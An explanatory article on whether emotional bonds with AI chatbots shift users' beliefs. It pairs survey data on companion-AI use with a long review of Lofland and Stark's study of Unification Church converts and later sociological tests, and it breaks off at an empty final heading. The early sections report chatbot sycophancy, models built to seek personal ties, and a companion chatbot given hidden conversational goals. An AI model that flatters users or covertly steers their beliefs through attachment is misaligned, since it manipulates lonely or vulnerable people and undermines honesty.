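# Emotional attachment to AI and its influence on what users believe

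## What it means for a bond to change a belief

Emotional attachment to AI is a lasting emotional tie between a person and a chatbot or other AI system. Some people form such ties with products sold as friends or partners, others with the general assistants they also use for work. Much of the research on these ties concerns loneliness and wellbeing. Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether the ties also change what people believe about politics, health, religion or AI itself.

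The puzzle of how a bond can change a belief is older than computers. A person comes to like someone whose views seem odd, and some months later shares those views. Sociologists have seen this in new religious movements, the neutral term for recent religious groups outside the established traditions (older writers often called them "cults"). Many recruits made friends in the group first and accepted its doctrine afterwards.

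Suppose Ruth moves to a new street and gets to know Len, next door, who thinks that Wi-Fi routers ruin people's sleep and unplugs his every night. She finds this silly. Over the winter Len feeds her cat, lends her a drill and listens when her mother falls ill. By spring Ruth unplugs her router too. Perhaps the friendship changed her mind, or perhaps it was something else that happened to come with the friendship.

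### Attachment, companions and persuasion

An affective bond is a positive emotional tie to a particular person, group or AI. Attachment is narrower: it is a lasting bond in which someone seeks the other out and feels distress at separation. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to emotional messages, applies this idea from the psychology of human relationships to AI. A chatbot is always available and never rejects anyone, which may appeal most to people who are anxious about their relationships. *INTIMA* also borrows the older notion of a parasocial bond, the one-sided tie that a viewer forms with a television presenter. The tie to a chatbot is also one-sided, even though the chatbot replies.

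Because of that asymmetry, researchers dispute whether a bond with AI meets the full psychological definition. They can study the bond without settling the dispute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used markers of attachment rather than the full definition. The main marker was how sad people felt each week when their conversations with a chatbot ended. The study also asked whether people felt understood, relied on the AI between sessions and were comfortable telling it personal things.

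A companion AI is a product sold for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI. The term "relationship-seeking AI" instead refers to a model's behaviour, and covers any model that acts as if it wants a personal tie with the user. Kirk and colleagues count humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user as such behaviour. A general assistant can do all of that. When they scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a ten-point scale of this behaviour, the scores rose by nearly a point a year, so companions and assistants have been getting harder to tell apart.

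Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a chatbot companion for a month and did not tell them until the end that it had a goal for each conversation. Learning this made some participants feel more in control, while others felt manipulated. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey in which 22% of American chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. Such feelings are a weak guide to whether manipulation changed anyone's beliefs, because people cannot report an influence they failed to notice, and a clumsy attempt may annoy them without changing their minds.

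Relational persuasion is the part of a belief change that is due to the bond with the source. It isn't always manipulative. Ruth has watched Len keep his word for months, so it is reasonable for her to give some weight to what he says, though his kindness to her cat may not show that he knows about routers. A chatbot's warmth is weaker evidence of good intentions than Len's, because it is a product of training and requires no sacrifice from the chatbot.

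### The counterfactual test

A bond helped persuade someone if the same words from a source without the bond would have moved them less. If Ruth would still have unplugged her router after hearing Len's exact speech from a stranger, her friendship with Len added nothing, but if she would have ignored the stranger, the friendship accounts for the difference.

Four things other than a bond can produce the same change of belief. The simplest is a good argument. Len may have shown Ruth a careful sleep study that would have convinced her no matter who showed it to her. This possibility matters a great deal with AI because current models can give well-informed, well-reasoned arguments. A user who changes her mind after a long talk with a chatbot she is fond of may simply have heard a better case than before.

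Another explanation is homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to become friends. Ruth may always have distrusted gadgets, which would explain both why she got on with Len and why she ended up agreeing with him. Users of AI can create the likeness themselves. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, found that 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. If such a user and her chatbot share an outlook, it may have been hers to begin with.

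Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The human equivalent would be Len nodding after Ruth said she had slept badly since the new router arrived. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. Kaffee and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that strengthen companionship, so a chatbot that invites a bond may well also agree too readily. Agreement can change a belief by hardening it, and a friend's agreement may harden it more than a stranger's. The test in that case is whether the same nod from a stranger would have left Ruth as sure.

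Repetition is the last of the four. People tend to find a claim more believable after hearing it several times, and Ruth has heard this one every week since November. Hearing it weekly in a radio advertisement might have had the same effect, without any emotional attachment.

This test leaves out one way a bond can change a belief. Ruth listened to Len's theory thirty times because she liked him, so in one sense the friendship caused the repetition. Because the test holds the words fixed, it attributes that effect to repetition and attributes to the bond only the extra weight it gave each hearing. A study of whether people with AI companions end up believing different things should count both effects, while a study of whether affection makes a claim more convincing should count only the extra weight. The two questions can have different answers, so a study of one does not settle the other.

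Nobody can repeat Ruth's winter under different conditions, so researchers compare groups. Randomisation assigns people to those groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them. It deals with homophily directly, because participants don't pick their own friend. It is also much easier with chatbots than with neighbours. Kirk and colleagues could randomly assign each participant to one of five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm.

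An interaction effect is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of another. Take four groups of people who rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that routers ruin sleep. The numbers are invented:

| | No argument | Hears the argument | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source is a stranger | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Source is a friend | 22 | 33 | 11 |

The argument shifts belief by 5 points when it comes from a stranger and by 11 when it comes from a friend. The interaction effect, 11 − 5 = 6 points, is the estimate of relational persuasion. Comparing only the two groups that heard the argument would give 8 points, which is 2 too many because the groups already differed by 2 points before anyone heard it.

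Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average. If the SD on the router question is 20 points, an effect of 6 points is 0.3 SD. That effect can then be compared with a result from a seven-point scale, although the conversion does not show whether a shift of that size matters in anyone's life.

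### What counts as a changed belief

A study may measure whether Ruth likes Len, trusts him, says she agrees with him, still holds the belief a year later, or acts on it. One can easily be true without the others. Plenty of people are fond of a friend they consider a crank. Ruth might say "you may be right" because it is late and she wants to go home, and a participant who rates a claim minutes after a pleasant chat may likewise be agreeing without believing it. Asking again some weeks later, when the chatbot is no longer involved, is a better check on belief. Even action can mislead, since Ruth might unplug the router to please Len while thinking it pointless.

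Kirk and colleagues divide liking into enjoying an experience and wanting more of it, because people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Neither is the same as trust. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults how far they trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them. Between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat on subjects such as elections, climate change and health, compared with 38% for advice about personal relationships. If closeness were the main source of trust in chatbots, one might expect the reverse. Most people's trust probably rests on a belief that the chatbot knows things, and any effect of a bond would add to that.

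Beliefs about the AI, such as that it is conscious, that it cares, or that it is more a friend than a tool, differ from beliefs about the rest of the world, such as whether a vaccine is safe or a tax is fair. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI shifted people's beliefs about AI consciousness. That change is real but unsurprising, because people were forming a view of the same chatbot that joked with them and talked about its feelings. Showing that the chatbot could also change someone's opinion on taxes would take separate evidence. The two kinds of belief may still be linked, since a user who decides that her chatbot is wise and means her well has a reason to believe what it says about other things.

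### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to about a third, and most of the difference comes from how the question was worded and who answered it. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked their 2,028 participants, a sample matched to the UK census, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. While 33% had, only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General assistants such as ChatGPT were the usual choice (68%), and just 5% had used AI made specifically for companionship. In a December 2025 survey, Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support. A quarter of these regular users had meaningful conversations with chatbots at least occasionally; the questionnaire's examples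 of such conversations included religion, morality and politics.

Two 2026 surveys suggest that about one American adult in ten talks to a chatbot about feelings and one in twenty uses one for company. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey, reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The Elon survey of May 2026 classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but that group included anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Among these companion users, 66% had used AI for amusement, about 32% had discussed their feelings with it, and 20% had turned to it when lonely. The last two figures equal roughly 9% and 5% of all adult internet users, very close to Pew's numbers.

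Young people are more likely than older people to get emotional support from chatbots. One in five American adults under 30 does so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But young adults are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, as McClain (2026) reported from the same research programme in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. The newest international figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) covered in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third of them had used AI as a companion. In most countries, they were more likely to rate that companionship as middling than as either good or poor.

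Distressed and lonely people tend to use AI more. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional or mental health support from it, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to use AI this way or resulted from it. This is another reason to use randomised groups when studying belief, because lonely or distressed people might be easier to persuade whether or not they had a chatbot.

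People can use AI companions without being attached to them. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's (2026) survey of 1,000 companion users, 53% did not consider their AI a friend, 31% did, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot. That answer is the closest to the distress at separation that defines attachment, and it represents about 6% of American adults online. A similar share of companion users, 26% (about 7% of online adults), had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with AI, and 11% (about 3% of online adults) had used it to explore whom or what to vote for. These totals don't show whether the people who would miss AI most are also the ones who use it to explore their beliefs or their vote.

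## Lofland and Stark's study of converts to the Unification Church

Two American sociologists, John Lofland and Rodney Stark, wrote the best-known account of people who made friends in a religious group before they believed its teachings. In the early 1960s Lofland spent more than a year observing the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) used those observations to set out seven conditions for conversion, the fifth of which was a friendship with a member.

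### The group and its observer

Lofland and Stark disguised everyone involved, calling the group the "Divine Precepts", its leader "Mr. Chang" and his missionary in America "Miss Lee". Miss Lee had visions as a teenager, attended a Methodist seminary in Japan and studied further in Canada, which matches the account of Young Oon Kim's life in *The Unification Church*, an online profile of the movement. Miss Lee arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five fully committed converts there. Two of the women left their husbands and children, local opinion turned hostile, and in December 1960 the group moved to a large city on the West Coast. It gained 15 more converts by mid-1963 and had over 150 adherents by the end of 1964.

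Chang taught that God would return the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967, and that those who joined early would hold the best positions afterwards. Members typically lived together, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

Lofland was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he met a member at a UFO convention. Miss Lee let him move into the group's house in March 1962, according to Michael Mickler's history of the church, which the blog post *From "The World Savers" to "Doomsday Cult"* (2011) quotes. She told him to leave in January 1963 because she found him sarcastic and thought his view of the group distorted. Lofland and Stark date his participant observation (joining in a group's life to study it) from early 1962 to mid-1963, so he presumably did the last few months of it while living elsewhere. They also drew on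 interviews with converts, families, workmates, clergymen and some people who took an interest but never converted. Lofland's notes, tapes and transcripts are in UC Davis Library's *Papers on the Unification Church*, where another researcher could in principle check the cases.

### Who counted as a convert

Lofland and Stark define conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. An observer can't see that happen, and people can easily say it has happened when it hasn't. Several people professed the doctrine, but every core member thought they were insincere. Core members were always convinced by people who gave time, energy and money, but they also accepted as believers four people who took no active part. A test based on such contributions would have excluded those four.

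Lofland and Stark divided converts into two grades. Verbal converts professed the belief and were considered sincere by the core members. Total converts also showed their commitment through deeds. By mid-1963, 21 people had become verbal or total converts. Most were white, Protestant and under 35, and many came from small towns and the lower middle class. Lofland and Stark had full information on all seven conditions in their model for 15 of the 21, and they report that everything they knew about the other six also fit the model.

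Snow and Machalek (1983), two sociologists of religion, list the paper among studies that treat group membership as a sign of conversion, and object that members of the same group can differ greatly in commitment. Lofland and Stark partly meet this objection by dividing converts into two grades. But the grades are still based on what people said and did, as judged by members who wanted the group to grow, and a person can do a great deal for a group while doubting what it teaches.

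### The funnel

Miss Lee's group meant to convert America, so in theory every American was a possible recruit. Lofland and Stark describe their seven conditions for conversion as a funnel, with each condition reducing the number of possible converts. They argue that a person had to meet all seven to convert, and that meeting them was enough.

The conditions are listed in the order in which they take effect, which may differ from the order in which they arose. For example, Merwin and Elmer, two of the earliest converts, were friends and workmates at a plywood plant before Miss Lee arrived, but their friendship could not help convert either of them until one had teachings to pass on to the other.

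Lofland and Stark's model of conversion begins with tension, a painful gap between the life a person has and the life they want. Elmer wanted to be an educated man and an inventor. He had collected a large library although he could barely read, and he was gathering materials to build a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. Minnie Mae, a housewife who had married at 15, wanted a happier marriage. Lofland and Stark thought such troubles were ordinary, but believed the converts had felt them more sharply and for longer than most people do.

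The next condition for conversion was a habit of explaining problems in religious terms. Most unhappy Americans did not look to religion. Some turned to psychiatry or radical politics, while others distracted themselves with work, drink or television. One former soldier met other conditions but could not settle on an explanation of what was wrong with him. He moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, and never converted.

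The third condition was seekership. Future converts had found the established churches inadequate and begun to search elsewhere. Some moved from one congregation to the next, and others read about spiritualism and reincarnation. One man attended Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening.

The fourth condition was a turning point, a moment when old plans had ended or failed and the person had to do something new. Merwin had bought a house to rent to students, but the city condemned it and he went bankrupt. Elmer had failed at college for the second time. Another convert had just failed the qualifying examinations for his doctorate. Such events made people more aware of their problems and left them with fewer obligations, which gave them the time and freedom to join something.

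### A bond with a member

Even people who met these four conditions usually found the doctrine strange when they first heard it. Lofland and Stark argue that an emotional bond with at least one member led them to believe it. They summarize conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

Miss Lee's own conversion in Korea is their clearest example. She had been ill for two years and was bedridden when her servant took her to see Chang. She recovered, felt happy and alive among his followers, and lived in his house because she enjoyed his company. She recalled that at that stage she "could not agree with the message intellectually", and she decided only later that it was true. Her bond with the group came before her belief, as the model requires. But her recovery also came before her belief, and it gave her a reason to believe Chang that did not depend on liking him.

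Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, was the most intellectual of the converts and became extremely attached to Miss Lee. For some weeks after he turned his life over to her, he still had what Lofland and Stark call the "intellect problem". He said that he had not fully reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but that Miss Lee kept answering his questions and he was beginning to close the holes. His case does not fit neatly into the two grades of conversion, because he committed himself before he was fully convinced. His devotion kept him close to Miss Lee while she argued with him, and perhaps also made her answers more convincing. Only the second effect would be relational persuasion in the strict sense, and his remark does not show whether the same answers from a stranger would have satisfied him.

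Belief often spread between people who were already friends. Miss Lee first formed a bond with Bertha, a housewife who had recently moved to the area. Bertha was friends with Minnie Mae and with Alice, who was married to Merwin, and Merwin was friends with Elmer. All of them converted. This suggests that friends influenced one another, but homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, could explain some of it. Elmer had already encouraged Merwin's interest in the occult, and both men had been disappointed in their ambitions. Two such people might have responded to the same message even if they had never met.

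Other bonds formed very fast. At a religious retreat, a young housewife saw Lester in a Bible class and felt "such love for him" before they had spoken. When she sought him out, he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was already on earth. Lester was at the retreat to find converts, though she thought they had met by chance. The group recruited mainly by having members pose as fellow seekers at religious gatherings.

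Lofland and Stark noticed sexual attraction in this meeting and in several other relationships that led to conversion. They add that quite a few such attachments did not lead to conversion.

### Bonds with people outside

The sixth condition is that recruits converted only if they had no close ties outside the group or if those ties could not influence them. A parent, spouse or close friend might object to the new belief, and the recruit would take the objection seriously because of their bond.

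Converts often faced little opposition from people outside the group. Some had recently moved and knew hardly anyone. Many people knew Lester through student religious clubs, but none was a personal friend, and his relations with his parents and step-parents were strained. When converts did have close friends, those friends were often seekers too and encouraged them to keep investigating.

A few converts kept a strong outside tie by not mentioning the group. One of them, a German immigrant in his early thirties, was devoted to his mother in Germany but did not write to her about the group until months after he had firmly accepted its teaching. She disowned him, but he had formed his belief without hearing her objections.

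The doctrine could also lead a convert to treat an objection as further evidence for his faith. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote his family a long letter about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He described this as the deepest hurt he had ever felt, but he reasoned that Jesus had also been rejected and that Miss Lee had warned of tests to come.

Conversion was hardest when someone close to the recruit was nearby and knew what was going on. A newly married student in his final year at the state university grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began tentatively to profess the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it but seemed embarrassed, even ashamed, at the group's gatherings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and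 it took months for him to lose the belief completely.

The student's case separates affection from belief more clearly than any other in the paper. No new argument had persuaded him that the doctrine was false. He chose between two attachments, and his belief faded after he had cut himself off from the people who shared it. Miss Lee and Lester had moved in the opposite direction, and their beliefs also changed last. But the student may have lost his faith for other reasons. Once he left, he no longer heard the doctrine repeated at meetings, and he was living with someone who had never accepted it.

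### From belief to total commitment

Lofland and Stark held that the first six conditions were enough to produce a verbal convert. A total convert also needed intensive interaction, by which they meant daily or even hourly access to committed members. This usually meant living with or very near those members.

Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer verbally agreed with Miss Lee many months before any of them gave much to the cause. This changed after she and Elmer moved into Alice and Merwin's home, within a few dozen yards of Minnie Mae and Bertha. The five then saw her every day, and over time they put all their money and effort into the group.

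Daily contact achieved what friendship had not partly because the doctrine explained even trivial events as moves in a war between good and evil spirits. People who heard it occasionally could agree with it in general, but those who lived among believers heard it applied to that day's weather or that morning's quarrel, and were always reminded that the end was near and that God needed workers. When a member had doubts, the others told her that Satan was attacking her and stayed with her until the doubts passed. The main duty of a total convert was to recruit strangers, which members found hard but could face more easily when others were doing it too.

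Members knew how much living together mattered, and their highest priority was getting sympathisers to move in. The German immigrant's older sister held out for 11 months before giving up her private flat. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and later returned to Germany as a missionary. Most verbal converts made the change within a few weeks or months. Those who accepted the doctrine but stayed away remained what Lofland and Stark call "partisan spectators".

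The sister's rapid change after so long a delay is good evidence that living with the group contributed to her conversion. But moving into a communal house is a large commitment, and people who agree to it may already be more willing to convert than those who refuse. McKinnon notes in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that sociologists have since disagreed about whether intensive interaction helps to cause conversion or follows from it.

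### The part played by prior beliefs

Lofland and Stark claimed that a bond with a member was one of seven necessary conditions for conversion, and that it worked on people who had already met the first four. This is much narrower than the claim people sometimes remember, that friendship can make anybody believe anything. The student's wife spent time with the group and had good reason to want to share her husband's new faith, but she could not. Lofland and Stark attributed this to the several conditions she did not meet.

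Converts also had to agree with some of the doctrine beforehand. Every convert already believed that spirits from a supernatural world intervene in this one, and that everything, including each human life, exists for a purpose. Chang's teaching specified which spirits were at work, what history had been leading up to, and what the converts' own part would be.

More specific beliefs mattered less. Fundamentalist Christianity, visions and the expectation that the world would soon end were all far from universal among future converts. Most had expected a vague "New Age" to arrive gradually, and came to think that God would impose it within a few years only when they converted. Lofland and Stark rejected two popular views, that people join groups whose ideas already match their own and that ideas hardly matter. In their account, bonds could change a person's beliefs considerably, from believing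 in spirits to believing in Mr. Chang, but they recorded no case of bonds turning a contented atheist into a follower.

Lofland and Stark also doubted that this group had any special hold over its converts. They thought other unusual religious groups would have suited most of them equally well, but Miss Lee and her followers happened to be there and ready to make friends.

### How far the evidence goes

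Lofland and Stark built their model from the same converts whose conversions it explains, so the fact that it fits all of them does not test it. A test would need new people, especially people who spent time with the group but did not join.

Lofland and Stark did not report how many visitors made friends in the group and left without converting, which makes it hard to judge how much friendship mattered. Suppose 100 people visited, 15 converted, and all 15 converts had a friend there. If 95 of the visitors had made a friend, we would expect about 14 of the 15 converts to have one even if friendship made no difference, so the finding would be very weak evidence that it did. If only 30 had made a friend, we would expect four or five converts to have one by chance, and 15 out of 15 would be striking. Stark later regretted this gap. In *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, Pitchford, Bader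 and Stark (2001) explain that he and Lofland had relied on narrative field notes and gathered far too little about people who never joined, so they could not test their explanation thoroughly.

The claim about tension also lacks a comparison group, so, as Snow and Phillips (1980) object in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, nobody can say whether the converts were more troubled than other people. They cite a 1957 survey in which roughly 41% of American adults reported marital problems and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. It is also not very surprising that the converts were already seekers, since the group looked for recruits at religious gatherings.

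McKinnon raises a different problem: much of the evidence consists of stories that converts told after they had converted. Such a story needs an initial trouble, a search and a turning point, much as Lofland and Stark's model does. The converts may have been unusually unhappy before they joined, or they may have picked out the unhappy parts of ordinary lives because those parts led up to the conversion. The delay before Lofland's observations makes this problem worse. The five converts from the Northwest, who supply many of the paper's fullest cases, had joined by the end of 1960, but Lofland didn't begin observing until 1962, and Miss Lee was recalling events from 1954.

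This objection applies less strongly to bonds than to tension or turning points. Pitchford and colleagues warn that converts tend to tell their stories to suit their group's doctrine, stressing a search for truth or a revelation and leaving out whom they knew. If so, converts' accounts would understate the role of friendship. Lofland also watched some of the later bonds form, and friendships between neighbours or workmates are easier to confirm than someone's state of mind years earlier. It is fairly safe to conclude that many of these converts were close to a member before they accepted the doctrine. Later tests of the model had to look beyond this one group to examine whether such closeness caused converts to accept it.

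### How Lofland changed his mind

Lofland told the group's story in his 1964 doctoral dissertation and then in a shorter book, *Doomsday Cult* (1966). A 1977 edition of the book added a long epilogue that updated the history and the theory, according to the sociologist James Richardson's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Doomsday Cult*.

By then Lofland was one of the model's critics. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), he presented new material on how the same movement sought converts a decade later, and he called the original model "antiinteractionist". He objected that it dwelt on what happened to converts and neglected what they did. He encouraged students to "turn the process on its head" and study how people convert themselves (quoted in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* entry *Conversion*). Bonds still matter on this view, because one way for people to convert themselves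 is to choose whom they spend their evenings with. But it changes how one reads Lester's case, since he may have attached himself to Miss Lee partly because he wanted her to be right.

In 1981 Lofland and Norman Skonovd described six patterns of conversion. Greil and Rudy (1984) point out in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that several of these could easily occur within a single group. This makes it doubtful that one sequence of steps fits every member.

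Accounts differ on how widely Lofland meant the seven conditions to apply. Greil and Rudy write that he and Stark never offered them as a general model, and that Lofland later complained about researchers who borrowed his model when they should have built their own. Breschel's encyclopedia entry on his career, *Lofland, John*, reports that by 1978 he described the model as an example of how to build one for a particular movement. Yet Snow and Phillips found that in 1966 he had called its application "universal". In the original paper, Lofland and Stark took a position between these two. They thought they had the rudiments of a general account of how people come to hold obscure and unpopular views of the world, but left open whether it would also explain a change from one widely held view to another.

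## Later tests of whether bonds cause conversion

After Lofland and Stark's study of converts to the Unification Church, other sociologists looked for the same seven conditions in groups ranging from Hare Krishna to the Mormons. They found little support for most of the conditions, but good support for bonds with members and frequent contact with them. However, most of this research showed more clearly how people came to join than why they came to believe.

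### A test in an American Buddhist movement

Snow and Phillips tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement from Japan that claimed over 200,000 American adherents. Members chanted a phrase to a small sacred scroll, expecting material, physical and spiritual benefits. Unlike Miss Lee's followers, they did not live communally. Snow took part for a year and a half as a nominal convert, attending meetings about three nights a week and sometimes giving testimony. He and Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which gave enough detail about the converts' earlier lives and how they joined.

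Friends had recruited 58% of these 330 people, relatives 24% and strangers 18%. Snow saw a similar pattern in his own chanting group, where 13 of the 15 most active members had joined through a spouse, relative, friend or acquaintance.

There was much less support for the conditions that were supposed to exist before any contact with the group. The 504 testimonies mentioned an average of three personal problems each, but this may not show that converts had felt tension beforehand, because some said they had discovered their problems only after they began to chant. One man had thought at the time that he was "pretty cool" and later decided that he had been "a total loser". Only 22% of the 330 had been religious seekers or had looked to the supernatural to solve their problems, while 35% had put their faith in things such as drugs, diets and exercise.

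Turning points were harder to judge. About 72% of the 330 mentioned a lost job, a divorce or another event that could count as one, but they seldom called it that. They reserved the phrase for moments when they came to feel at one with the movement, usually well after they had joined. One woman described such a moment at a 1974 convention, when the movement's leader, sitting five seats away, gave her a V sign.

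People could also convert to Nichiren Shoshu while keeping strong ties to outsiders. The movement regarded every outsider as a future member and constantly reminded converts to look after their old friendships. It also taught them that their own past actions had caused their troubles. One young woman stopped blaming her roommate for their quarrels, and the two began to get along.

The remaining conditions were the bond and intensive interaction. The person who recruited a newcomer usually became responsible for them, answering their questions, coaxing them to meetings and visiting to help with the chanting. Recruiters were instructed to build "a warm and close relationship". Snow and Phillips concluded that both conditions were essential in Nichiren Shoshu, and that conversion to any group was very unlikely without them.

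"Essential" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. The testimonies came from committed members and appeared in a newspaper that the movement used for recruiting, and nobody counted the friends and relatives who were invited to a meeting but did not go. Snow judged that the conversion of people recruited by strangers depended on friendships they made later, based on knowing some of these converts. But almost anyone who spends several evenings a week with the same people will make friends among them, so these friendships are weak evidence of this.

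Snow and Phillips suggest that a friend can tell someone about a movement they would otherwise never have come across, make its message more credible, and put pressure on them to consider it. Only the added credibility is clearly relational persuasion in the strict sense. The 82% figure covers everyone who came in through a friend or relative, including people who needed only to hear that the movement existed.

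### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the original one and the study of Nichiren Shoshu. The other eight groups included Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, the Mormons, a commune of "Jesus People" and a UFO cult. The figures below for these ten groups are the number of groups in which a condition seemed to hold, not the share of converts who met it.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu | The ten groups |
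|---|---|---|
| Tension | Common in testimonies, but perhaps a product of conversion | Common in converts' accounts, which are weak evidence of it |
| Religious outlook | 22% of converts | Common, but easy to find if one looks for it |
| Seekership | At most 22% of converts | 6 groups |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned a possible one | Common in converts' accounts, which are weak evidence of it |
| Bond with a member | 82% came through friends or relatives | 8 groups |
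| Weak ties outside | Not needed; outside ties often grew stronger | 6 groups |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | 9 or 10 groups |

Seekership and weak outside ties mattered mostly in groups, such as Hare Krishna, that the public looked down on and that asked members to give up their former lives. A person with an ordinary job can hear about chanting from a colleague, but someone who ends up in a secluded commune has probably gone looking for it. Parents are also more likely to object to the commune, so it matters more whether the recruit still listens to them. In respectable groups whose members kept their old roles, people could convert without having been seekers or losing touch with anyone.

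The count for intensive interaction is uncertain because Greil and Rudy had no evidence of it for the Mormons, although they wrote that such interaction mattered in all ten cases. They also stretched the condition to fit the UFO cult, whose leaders demanded total devotion to the group's goals but did not encourage members to spend much time together. People can be committed to a cause in this way without much contact with one another.

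Bonds seemed not to matter in two of the groups, the UFO cult and the Mormons. Robert Balch and David Taylor, who studied the cult, found that recruits almost never had close ties with members before joining and got little support from them afterwards. Greil and Rudy argue that neither group is a real exception because neither study showed anyone converting. The cult's recruits already saw themselves as "metaphysical seekers" and treated joining as one more step in their search. The study of Mormons recorded that people changed churches but gave no evidence that their outlook changed.

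This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that people who joined without friends in the group did not really convert. The two cases suggest a narrower and more useful claim, that people may need friends in a group before they will accept a teaching far from what they already believe, and may need them much less when the teaching is close.

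### Friends, relatives and strangers

It is easier to study how people are recruited than how they come to believe, and several researchers compared recruitment through friends with recruitment of strangers. In 1980 David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson published a comparison that covered religious and other movements. According to a blog post, *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), every group they studied except Hare Krishna had recruited more than half of its members through friends or relatives, and several had recruited over 90% that way.

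Hare Krishna was an exception because its devotees had to approach strangers. They lived communally and had left their jobs and families, so they had few outside friends to invite. Greil and Rudy still counted bonds as part of conversion to Hare Krishna, probably because recruits made friends with the devotees after meeting them as strangers.

In "Networks of Faith", also from 1980, Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge examined records of Mormon missionaries' success. Stark (1998) repeats the main result in *The Basis of Mormon Success*. About one in every thousand calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with half of the meetings arranged with someone in the home of the person's Mormon friend or relative. *Networks and religion* also gives rates of 7% and 8% for people whom missionaries reached through a referral.

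The 500-fold difference in conversion rates can't be attributed to friendship alone, because the two groups differ in how interested they already were. Missionaries who knock on doors reach people at random, while someone who agrees to meet them at a friend's house has already shown a good deal of interest. Stark writes that by the time missionaries appear, friends or relatives have often brought the person to a serious level of interest.

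An invented example shows how much this matters. Some Mormons talk about their faith to 1,000 friends, 20 of whom agree to meet the missionaries at a member's house, and 10 of those convert. The success rate is 50% among the friends who came to the house but 1% among all the friends. That 1% is still ten times the rate for strangers, though members may have chosen the friends they thought most likely to listen. Nobody knows how many friends really turn down such a meeting, so the true rate for friends can't be compared with the rate for strangers.

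The early history of the Mormon church contains evidence on both sides. Six men founded it in April 1830, and by September it had 62 members, mostly the founders' immediate relatives and closest friends. Then missionaries in Ohio converted Sidney Rigdon, a preacher, who recruited more than a hundred members of his congregation. Growth in Britain seems to have depended less on personal ties. A handful of missionaries landed at Liverpool in 1837, preached in public in Preston and had baptised several hundred people by the end of the year. By 1850 more than 30,000 Mormons lived in Britain, about six in ten of all Mormons.

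Stark attributes the British success mainly to poverty, resentment of churches that charged pew rent, and the prospect of emigrating to America with the church's help. The Times and Seasons blog post *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) notes that Stark also suspected that personal networks played a larger part in such mass conversions than first appears. Both explanations could be true, since a family that hoped for a farm in Utah had a reason to listen to a stranger and could then pass the message to neighbours.

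These figures conflict with an earlier study by John Seggar and Phillip Kunz, who interviewed Mormon converts for a 1972 paper and did not find that bonds with members were important. Snow and Phillips doubt that structured interviews held after conversion can settle the question. Greil and Rudy complain that the study did not show any change of outlook, and the same complaint applies to the missionary figures. Church records can show that somebody joined, but not what that person believed a year later, or whether they already believed most of the church's teachings before joining.

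### Joining first and believing later

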